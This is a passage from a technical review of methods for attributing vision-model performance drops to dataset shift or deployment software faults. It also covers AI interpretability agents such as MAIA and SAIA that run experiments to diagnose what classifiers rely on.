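For example, suppose the image-only classifier gives a source image a 75% probability of coming from the target. The weight for the mix is 0.75/0.25 = 3, because such images are three times as common in the target. A classifier that also uses the label gives a probability of 60%, for a ratio of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The weight for the relation is 1.5/3 = 0.5, so this label is half as common for such images in the target as in the source. The image has a weight of 3 in the estimate for new acquisition alone and 0.5 in the estimate for new annotation alone.

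The method assumes that the graph is correct, that the team has observed every variable in it, and that the mechanisms can change independently. It also assumes that the source contains every kind of example found in the target.

### Tests with known causes

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on coloured handwritten digits. In the source data, a digit's colour matched its label 85% of the time, while its shape matched only 75% of the time, so an ordinary network learned to rely on colour. When the researchers changed the relation between colour and label, the method correctly attributed the whole performance drop to that change. For a network trained to ignore colour, it attributed almost none of the drop to the same change. Attributions therefore depend on the model as well as the data, and a team has to repeat them after retraining.

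A harder test used generated faces and changed between one and six of nine mechanisms, each of which controlled an attribute such as baldness or glasses. It measured whether the method gave the largest shares of the drop to the changed mechanisms. The last column shows the expected result of random guessing.

| Mechanisms changed | Correctly identified | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11% |
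| 2 | 72% | 22% |
| 3 | 90% | 33% |
| 4 | 85% | 44% |
| 5 | 93% | 56% |
| 6 | 91% | 67% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that some of the changes didn't affect accuracy, so the method correctly gave them small shares. But the test checked only which mechanisms the method identified, not how much of the loss it attributed to each. The method was also given every attribute of every face. The researchers left out the mechanism that turns attributes into an image because it stayed the same and is hard to estimate, but a new scanner would change that mechanism.

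They tested the estimated shares in a simulation with one numerical input and one numerical output, where they could calculate the exact shares. The true share due to the changed relation between input and output was 0.17, measured in squared prediction error. With 1,000 samples, the estimate was typically off by about 0.18, which is more than the share itself. The typical error fell to about 0.12 with 10,000 samples and 0.04 with 50,000. Weights for whole images may be even harder to estimate.

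Another way to check an attribution is to correct the supposed cause and see whether performance recovers. Zhang and colleagues did this with a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from patient records. They trained it on data from the American Midwest, with many older patients removed, and tested it in the South. Their method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding older patients from the Midwest and retraining reduced the performance gap by 36.6%, more than retraining on the combined data or on the 250 available patients from the South. The result supports the attribution to age, although the extra training data could also have helped for other reasons.

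### Comparing the images that both settings share

Reweighting can't supply kinds of images that are missing from the source. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare source and target only on inputs that occur in both. They separate a changed mix of inputs from a changed relation between input and label by means of a shared distribution. In the shared distribution, the frequency of each kind of input is proportional to:

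source frequency × target frequency / (source frequency + target frequency)

Suppose a team moves a camera-trap model to a new forest, where some of the photographs are taken at night:

| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the source | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Frequency in the target | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Frequency in the shared distribution | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy in the source | 95% | 80% | – |
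| Accuracy in the target | 90% | 75% | 50% |

Overall accuracy is 89% in the source and 72% in the target. The method divides the 17-point drop into three parts:

- **More of the harder familiar images:** with the source accuracies but the shared mix, accuracy is (95 + 80)/2 = 87.5%. The loss is 1.5 points, because dusk photographs are more common in the shared mix than in the source.
- **A changed relation:** with the same shared mix but the target accuracies, accuracy is (90 + 75)/2 = 82.5%. The loss is 5 points.
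- **Images that were rare or absent in the source:** moving from the shared mix to the full target mix lowers accuracy to 72%. The loss is 10.5 points, mostly from the night photographs.

Each part of the drop suggests a different remedy. If familiar but harder images cause most of the loss, the team can give them more weight in training. If the relation between images and labels has changed, the team may need new labels or additional inputs. For unfamiliar images, the team has to collect and label examples.

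A team can train a domain classifier instead of sorting its images into groups by hand. It then weights each source image by its predicted probability of coming from the target, and each target image by its predicted probability of coming from the source. This assumes equal numbers of images from the two settings, but the weights can be corrected for unequal numbers. Images that the classifier can't confidently place get substantial weight, whichever setting they come from. The shared distribution can be defined in other ways, but Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions weren't very sensitive to the choice.

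Tests of the method used census data and models that predict whether a person has a job. In one experiment, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, while the target was the general population. The method attributed 17.2 points of the 17.4-point drop in accuracy to inputs that were rare or absent in the training data. Training on new data from all ages raised target accuracy from 66% to 73%. In another experiment, the training data included older people but overrepresented the young. The method then attributed more of the loss to inputs that were familiar from the training data but harder to predict, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

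The relation between inputs and labels can change because the model is missing an input, even if the labelling rule stays the same. Cai and colleagues trained a model on data from West Virginia without education data, then tested it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Most of the drop, 6.3 of 8.4 points, came from a changed relation. After they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. For a skin-lesion model, the missing input might be the patient's medical history, which a photograph doesn't show.

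### Individual variables and subgroups

A team may know that a change in the mix of inputs caused a loss but not which variable to investigate. Hierarchical decompositions first separate broad causes, as Cai and colleagues do, and then estimate how much individual variables contributed. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) does this without a full causal graph and gives confidence intervals for each share of the loss.

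They ask how well a change in a particular set of variables explains the pattern of losses across groups of patients:

share explained = 1 − (average squared difference between explained and actual loss) / (average squared actual loss)

Suppose accuracy stays the same for younger patients but falls by 20 points for an equally large group of older patients. A candidate change that would lower accuracy by 10 points in both groups matches the average loss, but explains only 1 − (100 + 100)/(0 + 400) = 50% of the pattern. A change that would lower accuracy by 2 points for younger patients and 18 for older patients explains 1 − (4 + 4)/400 = 98%. The method evaluates many sets of variables this way and uses Shapley values to divide the result among individual variables.

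Feng and colleagues applied the decomposition to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general and 53% for those with heart failure. An ordinary test found a significant change in nearly every variable, so it did little to narrow down the cause. The decomposition attributed the drop mainly to the mix of inputs, and two diagnoses related to drugs and mental health had the largest estimated contributions. Clinicians found this plausible, because more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals showed that the data were insufficient to rank the two diagnoses.

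*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) focuses on performance losses that an average can hide. Its method, SHIFT, first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more performance than the team will tolerate. If so, it tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the loss. In one simulation, two variables changed but only one affected the model's performance. SHIFT identified the one that did, while three ordinary tests for shift flagged both.

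Singh and colleagues also studied a readmission model that moved from an academic hospital to one serving mainly disadvantaged patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the target. The number of emergency visits was the top explanation for both the changed mix and the changed relation, so they checked the data. They found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently, which meant that part of the apparent difference between patients came from a fault in the data pipeline. After they corrected it, the changed mix no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

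SHIFT keeps a candidate explanation unless the data contradict it. With few labelled examples, it may therefore keep many wrong ones, and an expert has to check the explanations it keeps.

Both Feng and colleagues and Singh and colleagues also studied a model that predicts public health insurance, trained on data from Nebraska and tested in Louisiana. Feng and colleagues found that income contributed most to the changed relation, while Singh and colleagues found that demographic variables could explain the losses. One likely reason for the difference is that Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as baseline variables, which don't get shares of their own. Singh and colleagues then updated the model only for the affected subgroup and the demographic variables, which raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.748. Retraining the model for everyone gave an AUC of 0.730.

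### Scanners and annotators in medical segmentation

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, December 2025) extended the Shapley method to segmentation. Their models mark multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. The data covered 53 patients from four medical centres, with annotations by seven people.

The causal graph has separate mechanisms for acquisition, in which a given scanner produces an image, and annotation, in which a given annotator outlines the lesions in that image. For each mechanism, the researchers trained a network to distinguish source from target examples and used its outputs to calculate the weights. To reduce overfitting on so few patients, they penalised abrupt changes in each network's outputs and averaged its predictions over altered copies of the scans.

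One experiment used a model trained on one person's annotations and tested against those of the others. The other used a model trained on data from three centres and tested on data from the fourth. The table shows the estimated contribution of each change to the drop, in percentage points, with its spread. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and annotated lesion areas, and F1 is a second measure of agreement.

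| What the researchers changed | Mechanism | Drop in Dice score | Drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Annotation | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 12.8 ± 14.8 |
| Annotator | Acquisition | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 5.8 ± 12.3 |
| Centre | Annotation | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 8.4 ± 9.8 |
| Centre | Acquisition | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 14.2 ± 12.9 |

The mechanism that the researchers had deliberately changed received the larger average share of the drop in both experiments. This was their only check on the attributions, and it supports which mechanism had the larger share but not the sizes of the shares. In seven of the eight cells the spread is larger than the average, so a hospital could not tell from these figures whether a new scanner would lower performance by two points or ten.

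In each experiment, the method also attributed part of the drop to the other mechanism. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that different annotators may have labelled different patients, or that annotation habits may have drifted over time. Errors in the weights could have the same effect, and 53 patients is a small sample compared with the thousands that the simulation by Zhang and colleagues needed. Gordaliza and colleagues leave testing the method on synthetic data with known shares to future work. If the results hold up, a hospital that changes annotators should first standardise its annotation rules, and one that changes scanners should first harmonise its images.

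### When source and target barely overlap

A classifier can sometimes identify the hospital an image came from with almost perfect accuracy, as Zech and colleagues found for X-rays. Attribution methods rely on the few images that such a classifier classifies with low confidence.

If the classifier gives one source image a 99.9% probability of coming from the target, the Shapley method gives that image a weight of 0.999/0.001 = 999, compared with 1 for an image that the classifier considers equally likely to come from either setting. The estimated accuracy can then depend on whether the vision model labeled this one image correctly.

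Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their weights vary and suggest better ways of estimating them. In their simulation, with 1,000 to 10,000 samples, logistic regression, a simpler domain classifier, estimated the changed relation's share of the drop more accurately than their usual classifier did. However, its weights were still wrong with 50,000 samples.

Cai and colleagues' method limits the weights. The same two images would get weights of 0.999 and 0.5, so neither could dominate the estimate. But the estimate can still depend on too few images. If the classifier gives 990 of 1,000 source images a 0.1% probability of coming from the target and the other ten a 50% probability, those ten carry 83% of the total weight. The estimate of the changed relation then mostly describes ten unusual images. Cai and colleagues state that their decomposition isn't valid when the settings share no inputs.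 A team should check how many images carry most of the weight before it relies on the shares.

### Choosing variables for images

The hierarchical methods work best with tables, where each column has a fixed meaning. The same pixel may show tissue in one image and background in the next, so knowing that pixel 4,017 accounts for 2% of a performance drop would not help anyone fix the model.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the whole image as one variable. They applied their method to the Camelyon17 tumour patches, using features from a network trained on ImageNet. For models trained at one hospital and tested at another, the method attributed most of the loss to changes in the mix of images and little to changes in the relation between image and label. They note that this agrees with other studies, in which adapting models to unlabelled target images improved their accuracy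 on this dataset. But nobody knows the true shares, and the method doesn't separate the effects of the stain, the scanner and the patients.

The share of the drop attributed to each change can also depend on the features a network learns. Cai and colleagues compared two networks on satellite photographs from FMoW, with images from before 2013 as the source and images from 2016 onwards as the target. One network had ordinary training, and the other used DANN, which trains a network to produce features from which a classifier can't tell source and target apart. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

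| Cause of the loss | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| More of the harder familiar images | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed relation between features and label | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Images rare or absent in the source | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN made the features from the two periods more alike, but similar features then went with different labels, so the total loss hardly changed. Although both networks used the same photographs and labels, the relation between features and labels changed in only one of them. Such a change is therefore not evidence of a new labelling rule.

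For images, Feng and colleagues suggest using a small number of features or extracting concepts that people can interpret, and say that direct analysis of images needs more work. Singh and colleagues tested the first stage of SHIFT on online comments, each represented by 768 numbers, and detected losses of accuracy. To find the cause, SHIFT would need concepts specified in advance. A team could take these from its records, such as which scanner was used, or from a slice discovery tool, but it can't attribute any of the drop to a cause that nobody has named.

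### The assumed graph

The pneumonia example from the section on unlabelled images shows how much the graph can matter. When the disease became rarer but looked the same, the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

If the team assumes that disease causes the image, the method attributes the whole eight-point loss to the change in how common the disease is. If the team instead assumes that the image determines the label, accuracy would be 83% with only the new mix of images and 54.4% with only the new relation between image and label. The Shapley method then attributes a gain of 10.3 points to the changed mix and a loss of 18.3 points to the changed relation. The total is still a loss of eight points, but the team might look for a change in the labelling rule that never happened.

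The appropriate graph depends partly on where the labels come from. For Camelyon17, Zhang and colleagues drew the arrow from image to label because pathologists had labelled the images by looking at them. If the label is a diagnosis from another test, an arrow from disease to image may be more suitable.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the method needs to be given a causal graph because data alone generally can't show which variable causes which. They accept that a wrong graph can spread the loss over more mechanisms than necessary, but think the result may still be reasonable. Ignoring causes worked badly in their test on coloured digits. When they considered only how common each colour was, the method never attributed loss to colour. The colours were as common as before, and only their relation to the label had changed.

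Feng et al. and Singh et al. need less causal knowledge, but they still have to propose how a change in one variable would affect the others. They then check how well each proposal fits the observed losses. This can expose a poor explanation, but it can't show that the best available explanation identifies the true cause.

### Labels from both settings

All these methods need labelled images from both the source and the target. The methods of Zhang and colleagues and Cai and colleagues also require a score that is an average over examples, such as accuracy, so they don't directly apply to the AUC of the X-ray model or the macro F1 used for iWildCam.

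A team can sometimes avoid importance weights by collecting new labels to measure the missing combinations. In the tumour example, the old annotators could label a random sample of images from the new hospital. The model's accuracy on these labels would be 0.80, the value for new acquisition with old annotation. The new annotators could label a sample of the old hospital's images, which would give 0.86 for old acquisition with new annotation. With four independent samples of 1,000 images, one for each combination, the margin of error for each share would be about ±2.4 percentage points.

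This comparison still counts every difference between the images as a difference in acquisition, including differences between the patients. With tissue slides, the team can separate the two by scanning the same slides on both machines.

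## Is the cause a change in the data or a fault in the software?

A drop in accuracy may come from a deployment fault, a software error introduced when a team moves a model or connects it to other programs. A fault can look just like a shift because other software decodes, resizes and rescales each image before the model receives it. If that software swaps the red and blue channels, an attribution method will attribute the loss to acquisition, and the hospital may look for a problem with its scanner. The most direct check is to run the same stored images through the original system and the deployed one, since any difference in the results must come from the software. Methods that use only unlabelled target images can separate some kinds of shift, but they can't tell a software fault from a new scanner.

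### Faults without an error message

Networks differ in the input format they expect. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that MobileNet takes colours in the order red, green, blue, while VGG takes blue, green, red. MobileNet also expects values from −1 to 1, and DenseNet expects values from 0 to 1. A program that supplies the wrong format still runs, because the array has the right shape. If MobileNet receives values from 0 to 1, black becomes mid-grey and the picture loses half its contrast.

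Qiu and colleagues ran several ImageNet classifiers on phones and introduced one fault at a time:

| Fault | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Different resizing routine | 1 to 3 |
| Colour channels in the wrong order | 7 to 19 |
| Wrong range of values | up to 20 |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21 to 39 |

A resizing routine can change the model's input considerably even when it lowers accuracy only slightly. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank the same face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels with different software libraries. The more a routine shrinks an image, the larger the area it must average over to do so properly. The routines they tested from PyTorch and TensorFlow used a small fixed area and skipped pixels, which made hair and glasses look jagged.

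The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much two sets of images differ in a network's features and is 0 for identical sets. The outputs of two routines from the Pillow library differed by 0.64, but outputs from Pillow and PyTorch differed by 4.36, which is more than the 2.98 between real faces and faces from a strong image generator. A test for shift could therefore raise an alarm even if the original photographs are the same. FID doesn't measure accuracy, so these figures don't show how many predictions would change.

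Programs also differ in how they decode JPEG files and round numbers. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that such mismatches lowered performance by up to 9.97% in classification and 10.67% in object detection. One of these mismatches occurs because some programs add one pixel when they convert a detector's output into a box, and others don't. If a correct box of 10 by 10 pixels becomes 11 by 11, the two boxes share only 100/121 = 83% of their combined area. For a box of 200 by 200 pixels, the figure is 99%. The error therefore matters mainly for small objects, and it could be mistaken for an increase in distant objects in the target data.

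### Faults in model conversion

To run a model on a phone or a specialised chip, a team usually converts it to another file format, often with less precise numbers. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) found that 147 faults, or 48.4% of those it identified, arose during conversion. In 4.1% of these, the conversion appeared to succeed but produced an unexpected model. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) described an image that a model classified as "0" in one software framework and "8" after conversion to another.

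Conversion at full precision now seems much more reliable. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with current tools. All 34 converted models that strictly kept 32-bit numbers predicted the same class as the original for every test input.

Conversion to 8-bit numbers caused more trouble. EfficientNet B0 lost between 9 and 84 points of accuracy, depending on the converter. Any accuracy test would reveal a loss that large. ResNet-50 lost only 0.15 points in one conversion, but 4.07% of its predictions changed, about 320 of 7,854. The conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, and the remaining changes, about 100, replaced one wrong answer with another.

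These changed predictions don't necessarily indicate a bug. Most were for images where the original model gave its top classes nearly equal scores. An 8-bit conversion also needs sample images to set its number ranges, and two conversions that differed only in those samples produced different predictions 3.44% of the time. A team should therefore decide beforehand how many changed predictions it will accept.

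### Running the same images through both systems

A reference-image check works as follows:

1. The team stores a fixed set of original image files, along with the original system's predictions and intermediate results.
2. It feeds the files into the deployed system at the point where new images enter.
3. It compares the predictions image by image, as well as overall accuracy.
4. If they differ, it compares the decoded pixels, the network's input and the output of each layer. The first large difference shows where to look.

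For each layer, Qiu and colleagues divide the typical difference between the two outputs by the range of that layer's values. In an 8-bit MobileNet v2 that had stopped working, this ratio jumped at the second layer. When the model used a slower reference version of the same operations, the ratio stayed below 10% in every layer, so the fault lay in the fast version of one operation.

A swapped colour order is even easier to confirm. If the two network inputs differ, the team swaps the channels in one of them and compares again. If they now match, one line of code will correct the fault.

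Rane found that reference images work better when the original model's two highest class probabilities are close. He selected the 200 training images for which they were closest. One 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50 changed the predictions for 51 of these images, compared with 10 of 200 random images. Across the image classifiers, all 40 converted versions that altered 0.5% or more of the test predictions also changed at least one prediction among the 200, while none of the 27 that left the test predictions unaltered did. Rane gave every system the same prepared input, so his experiments didn't cover faults in decoding or resizing, which a team can catch only by starting from the original files.

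The check also misses anything that happens before it reads the stored files, such as the colour inversion in Mount Sinai's X-ray archive. Finding such causes requires data lineage, the record of how each input was produced, including the device, export settings and software versions. If accuracy falls at every site on the day of a software update, the update is the likely cause, whereas a fall limited to images from one scanner is a reason to check that scanner and its export settings first.

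### Identifying the kind of shift without labels

If the software passes these checks, the team still needs to know what changed in the images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, distinguish label shift (here, a change in disease frequency) from covariate shift when the new images have no labels. They use the diagnostic model's outputs, which respond strongly to a change in disease frequency, and the features of a separate network trained without labels, which respond more to changes in scanners and patient groups. On mammograms, the outputs alone detected only 25% of scanner changes, while such features detected at least 80%.

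The method works in four steps:

1. It tests whether the outputs or the features differ between source and target. If neither does, it reports no shift.
2. It estimates the disease frequency in the target from the model's outputs and resamples the source images to match it.
3. It compares the features again. If they no longer differ significantly, it reports a label shift.
4. If the features still differ, the look of the images has changed. The method then checks the outputs. If they differed before the resampling but not after it, both kinds of shift are present. Otherwise it reports only a covariate shift.

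Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They created shifts by changing the proportions of diseases, scanners, sites and sexes in the samples.

| Shift | Target images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Disease frequency | 500 | 85% |
| Disease frequency | 1,000 | 95% |
| Acquisition | 500 (1,000 for mammograms) | 89% |
| Acquisition and disease frequency, retina | 1,000 | 100% |
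| Acquisition and disease frequency, mammograms | 1,000 | 79% |
| Acquisition and disease frequency, X-rays | 1,000 | 77% |

Mixed shifts are harder, perhaps because the estimate of disease frequency assumes that each class still looks the same. The method also relies on a difference ceasing to be statistically significant, which can happen just because there are too few images. It can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, since both change how the images look. Swapped colour channels would fall into the same category, so a team should run the reference images first.

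### Estimating the gain from a repair

A software fault and a shift in the data can occur at the same time. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimate, before target labels are available, how much performance a repair would recover. They separate a change in the population from a change in how software produces the model's inputs, and reproduce both on labelled source data. They reweight the source examples to match the target population, and introduce the same software fault into the examples while keeping their labels.

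The earlier scanner example shows why both steps matter. The model is right on 95% of images from scanner A and 75% from scanner B, and B's share rises from 10% to 50%. Suppose the team also swaps the colour channels in its labelled source images, as the faulty software does, and measures 85% for A and 55% for B. Overall accuracy is then:

| | Old scanner mix | New scanner mix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct channels | 93% | 85% |
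| Swapped channels | 82% | 70% |

Repairing the fault would gain 15 points in the new mix. Testing on the source images without reweighting them would show a gain of only 11.

The wrong calculation can give a worse estimate than assuming that nothing has changed. Leest and colleagues studied a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. They simulated a fault that set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero. Reweighting alone treats these customers as truly inactive, and inactive customers cancel more often. Its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.16 on average, while assuming no change gave an average error of 0.09.

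The method doesn't find faults by itself. It needs lineage records that show which inputs a fault affected and how to reproduce the fault. It also needs some variables that the fault left intact, from which to calculate the weights. Among examples with the same values of these variables, the other features and the outcomes must have the same distribution as before.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets with real population differences and simulated faults, such as missing values, outdated records and changed units. On the twelve datasets that form a standard benchmark, its accuracy estimates under missing values were off by 1.70 points on average, compared with 2.55 for reweighting alone and 3.38 for assuming no change. Including the population change also improved estimates of how much a repair would help, for every dataset group, type of fault and measure they report. But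 in a twelve-week example, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in a week when the share of cancellations nearly doubled.

All these datasets were tables, and the main experiments assumed that the team had already identified every fault. Reproducing a fault may be easier with images, since the team can run the faulty code on its source images, but the experiments don't show how accurate the estimates would be for image data.

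### Causal maps of the whole system

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose a way to search for an unknown cause. A map is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the search goes through three levels:

1. **The whole system:** did the change start in the data pipeline, the model or the program that uses the predictions? The answer tells the team whom to contact.
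2. **One part of the system:** which processing step or setting changed, such as a software version or a failed job?
3. **The outside world:** if the search finds no internal cause, could an external change explain the shift? For a hospital, this might be a new referral policy that brings in different patients.

At each level, an attribution method such as Shapley values identifies the most likely source. The search can fail to find the cause when the change appears in the first recorded input and no known outside event explains it.

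The maps are only a proposal so far. Leest and colleagues illustrate them with an invented company that sends offers to customers, and leave experiments and case studies to future work. Their 2026 results support separating population changes from software changes but don't test the maps. The approach requires a record that links each decision to every earlier step, but existing lineage tools often cover only the data pipeline and track whole tables or columns.

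### How retraining can hide a fault

The right response depends on the cause. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) points out that a model needs recalibration when a disease becomes rarer or more common. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the same correction can do serious harm when the images' appearance has changed instead.

Correcting for label shift when the cause is a software fault can reduce accuracy further, as the pneumonia model that relies on a shadow shows. In the source data, half the patients have pneumonia, 60% of X-rays show the shadow, and the model is 80% accurate. Suppose a software fault hides the shadow in 40% of the X-rays that contain it, while the patients stay the same. Only 36% of X-rays then show the shadow, and accuracy falls to 68%. A program that assumes label shift would estimate from the 36% that only 10% of patients have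 pneumonia, and would lower the probability of pneumonia for a patient with a visible shadow from 75% to 25%. The model would then classify every patient as healthy and accuracy would fall to 50%, whereas correcting the fault would have restored it to 80%.

Retraining on the faulty images is less drastic, but it can't recover information that the fault has destroyed, such as the hidden shadows. Swapping colour channels destroys no information, so retraining might restore most of the accuracy. But the hospital would have paid for new labels and training when a one-line correction would have been enough, and the fault would still be there. If a later update puts the channels back in the right order, the model will receive images unlike those it was retrained on, and its accuracy may fall again.

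## Can an AI agent find the cause by running experiments?

An AI agent can find some causes of failure by running experiments on a vision model. In a 2026 test with planted software faults, an agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 healthy ones unchanged. A script did almost as well on kinds of fault known when it was written, so the agent's main advantage was with unfamiliar faults. Researchers could check these results because they had planted the faults. The results are much weaker evidence about natural shifts, such as a move to a new hospital, where nobody knows the true cause.

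### How a diagnostic agent works

A diagnostic agent is a language model with tools that tests another model and reports what is wrong with it. Suppose a user asks why a classifier often misses Labradors. The agent then works in a loop:

1. It states a hypothesis, such as "the classifier needs to see grass".
2. It writes a short program that collects, generates or edits suitable images, for example by replacing the grass in a photograph with snow.
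3. The program runs the classifier on these images and returns its scores.
4. The agent compares the scores with the hypothesis, which it then keeps, changes or drops.
5. It repeats these steps until the results are consistent, and reports its conclusion in words.

A slice discovery tool can only sort the images a team already has, while an agent can generate new images, such as a distant Labrador on grass and a close one in snow, to find out whether snow or distance causes the errors.

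*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduced this design for vision models with a system called MAIA. MAIA used GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images. It had tools to find the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest scores, generate or edit images, and have a second copy of GPT-4V describe them. The second copy wasn't shown the earlier results, which made it less likely to describe only what the hypothesis predicted. Researchers still use the design. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to name the visual concepts inside a network and instructs it to conclude after 25 rounds.

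Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons, units that respond to a concept the researchers chose, such as stripes. Human judges saw the true concept and two descriptions of it, and picked the better one. They preferred MAIA's description in 73% of comparisons with MILAN, an older method that describes a fixed set of images without running experiments. They preferred it in 53% of comparisons with human experts who had the same tools, so MAIA and the experts did about equally well.

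MAIA also helped reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut. The network had learned four dog breeds from generated pictures in which each breed usually had its own background. Its accuracy was 73.1% on a test set with different pairings. MAIA examined 50 of the network's neurons and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A new final layer that used only these neurons reached 83.7%, compared with 75.7% for 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method from the same data. The statistical method reached 86.5% when it had a small dataset without the shortcut, so a team that can collect such images may not need the agent for this task.

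MAIA sometimes drew conclusions from too few images or looked mainly for evidence that supported its first idea. Its tools also made mistakes. The image editor often failed to remove objects, so the researchers told MAIA to ask for replacements instead, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie. They warn that people still need to supervise the agent and that it may miss problems.

### Testing the agent's conclusion

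Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a check to this loop. Their agent, SAIA, looks for attributes that raise or lower a model's score for an object. It first runs experiments as MAIA does, using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Once it has a conclusion, a self-reflection stage begins:

1. A separate copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of images that should get high scores if the conclusion is right, and ten that should get low scores. All of them include the object.
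2. An image generator produces the pictures, and the tested model scores them.
3. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA reports its conclusion.
4. If not, SAIA looks for another explanation of the scores and starts a new round of experiments.

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears best in educational settings. The check showed that the highest scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear, whether or not the setting was educational. SAIA then tested that explanation. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and the limit was ten. Each round took 10 to 20 minutes, and a ten-round run cost about $3.

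To find out how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 kinds of known dependence, such as on colour, material, background, or the age or sex of a person in the picture. Each model combines two existing networks. The first detects an object, such as a bird, and gives it a score. The second checks for an attribute, such as a beach. The model keeps the score if the beach is present and reduces it by a set amount if not. With a 90% reduction, a bird that scores 0.8 on a beach would score 0.08 in a city.

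The main measure was how accurately SAIA's description predicted the model's behaviour on 20 generated images, ten expected to score high and ten expected to score low. If eight of the first ten score high and seven of the other ten score low, the description is right for 15 of 20 images, or 75%. Average accuracy rose with more rounds of self-reflection and ended well above that of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model.

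SAIA has an advantage on this measure because it uses almost the same test to decide when to stop. Li and colleagues partly controlled for this by running ten independent agents without self-reflection and keeping the description that predicted best, but SAIA still did better. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 was given the true dependence and chose between SAIA's description and another method's. It picked SAIA's about 60% of the time when the planted dependence was strong, a smaller advantage than the main measure might suggest. SAIA also scored lower on dependences that are rare in real life, such as an apron detector responding more strongly to men. The language model's prior associations may have influenced which hypotheses it tried.

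Ten other models depended on two attributes. Five required both, for example that a bench be wooden and on a beach. SAIA named both attributes for four of these five, while the agent without self-reflection named both for none. The other five models needed only one of the two attributes. SAIA fully described one of these models, and the other agent described none. For the model that preferred benches that were either wooden or on a beach, SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches in natural settings. SAIA may stop looking once it has found one attribute that raises the score.

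### What SAIA found in existing models

Li and colleagues then tested CLIP and YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving. For each suspected attribute, they compared the average scores of images with and without it, first on generated images and then on real photographs:

| Model and object | Attribute | Generated images, with / without | Photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
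| CLIP, scientist | traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

All the differences go in the same direction on photographs as on generated images, so they are not just a quirk of the image generator. But photographs with a crosswalk may also differ in lighting or in how far away the pedestrians are, so crosswalks may not account for all of the 0.42 difference for pedestrians. For a fifth dependence, involving wine glasses in CLIP, the difference shrank from 0.06 on generated images to 0.01 on photographs.

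These findings also don't show how many errors a dependence causes. For example, a classroom is often good evidence that someone is a teacher, and SAIA doesn't assess whether relying on this cue is harmful.

The image generator can hide a dependence as well as create one. When Li and colleagues asked for "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always drew a man. A tie detector that relies on the presence of a man would then score nearly every picture highly, leaving the agent no difference in scores to explain. In tests with this detector, SAIA found the dependence whatever the generator's mix of men and women, but it needed more rounds when most of the people were men. In another test, half of the generator's instructions were blank, so it drew unrelated pictures. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of these trials.

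### Repairing models without being told what is wrong

SAIA describes what a model relies on but doesn't change the model. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can also repair deployment faults. They planted faults in two classifiers (ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16), a segmentation model and an object detector. The faults were like those that arise when a team moves a model to another system. They ran a Claude Opus 5.5 agent 183 times.

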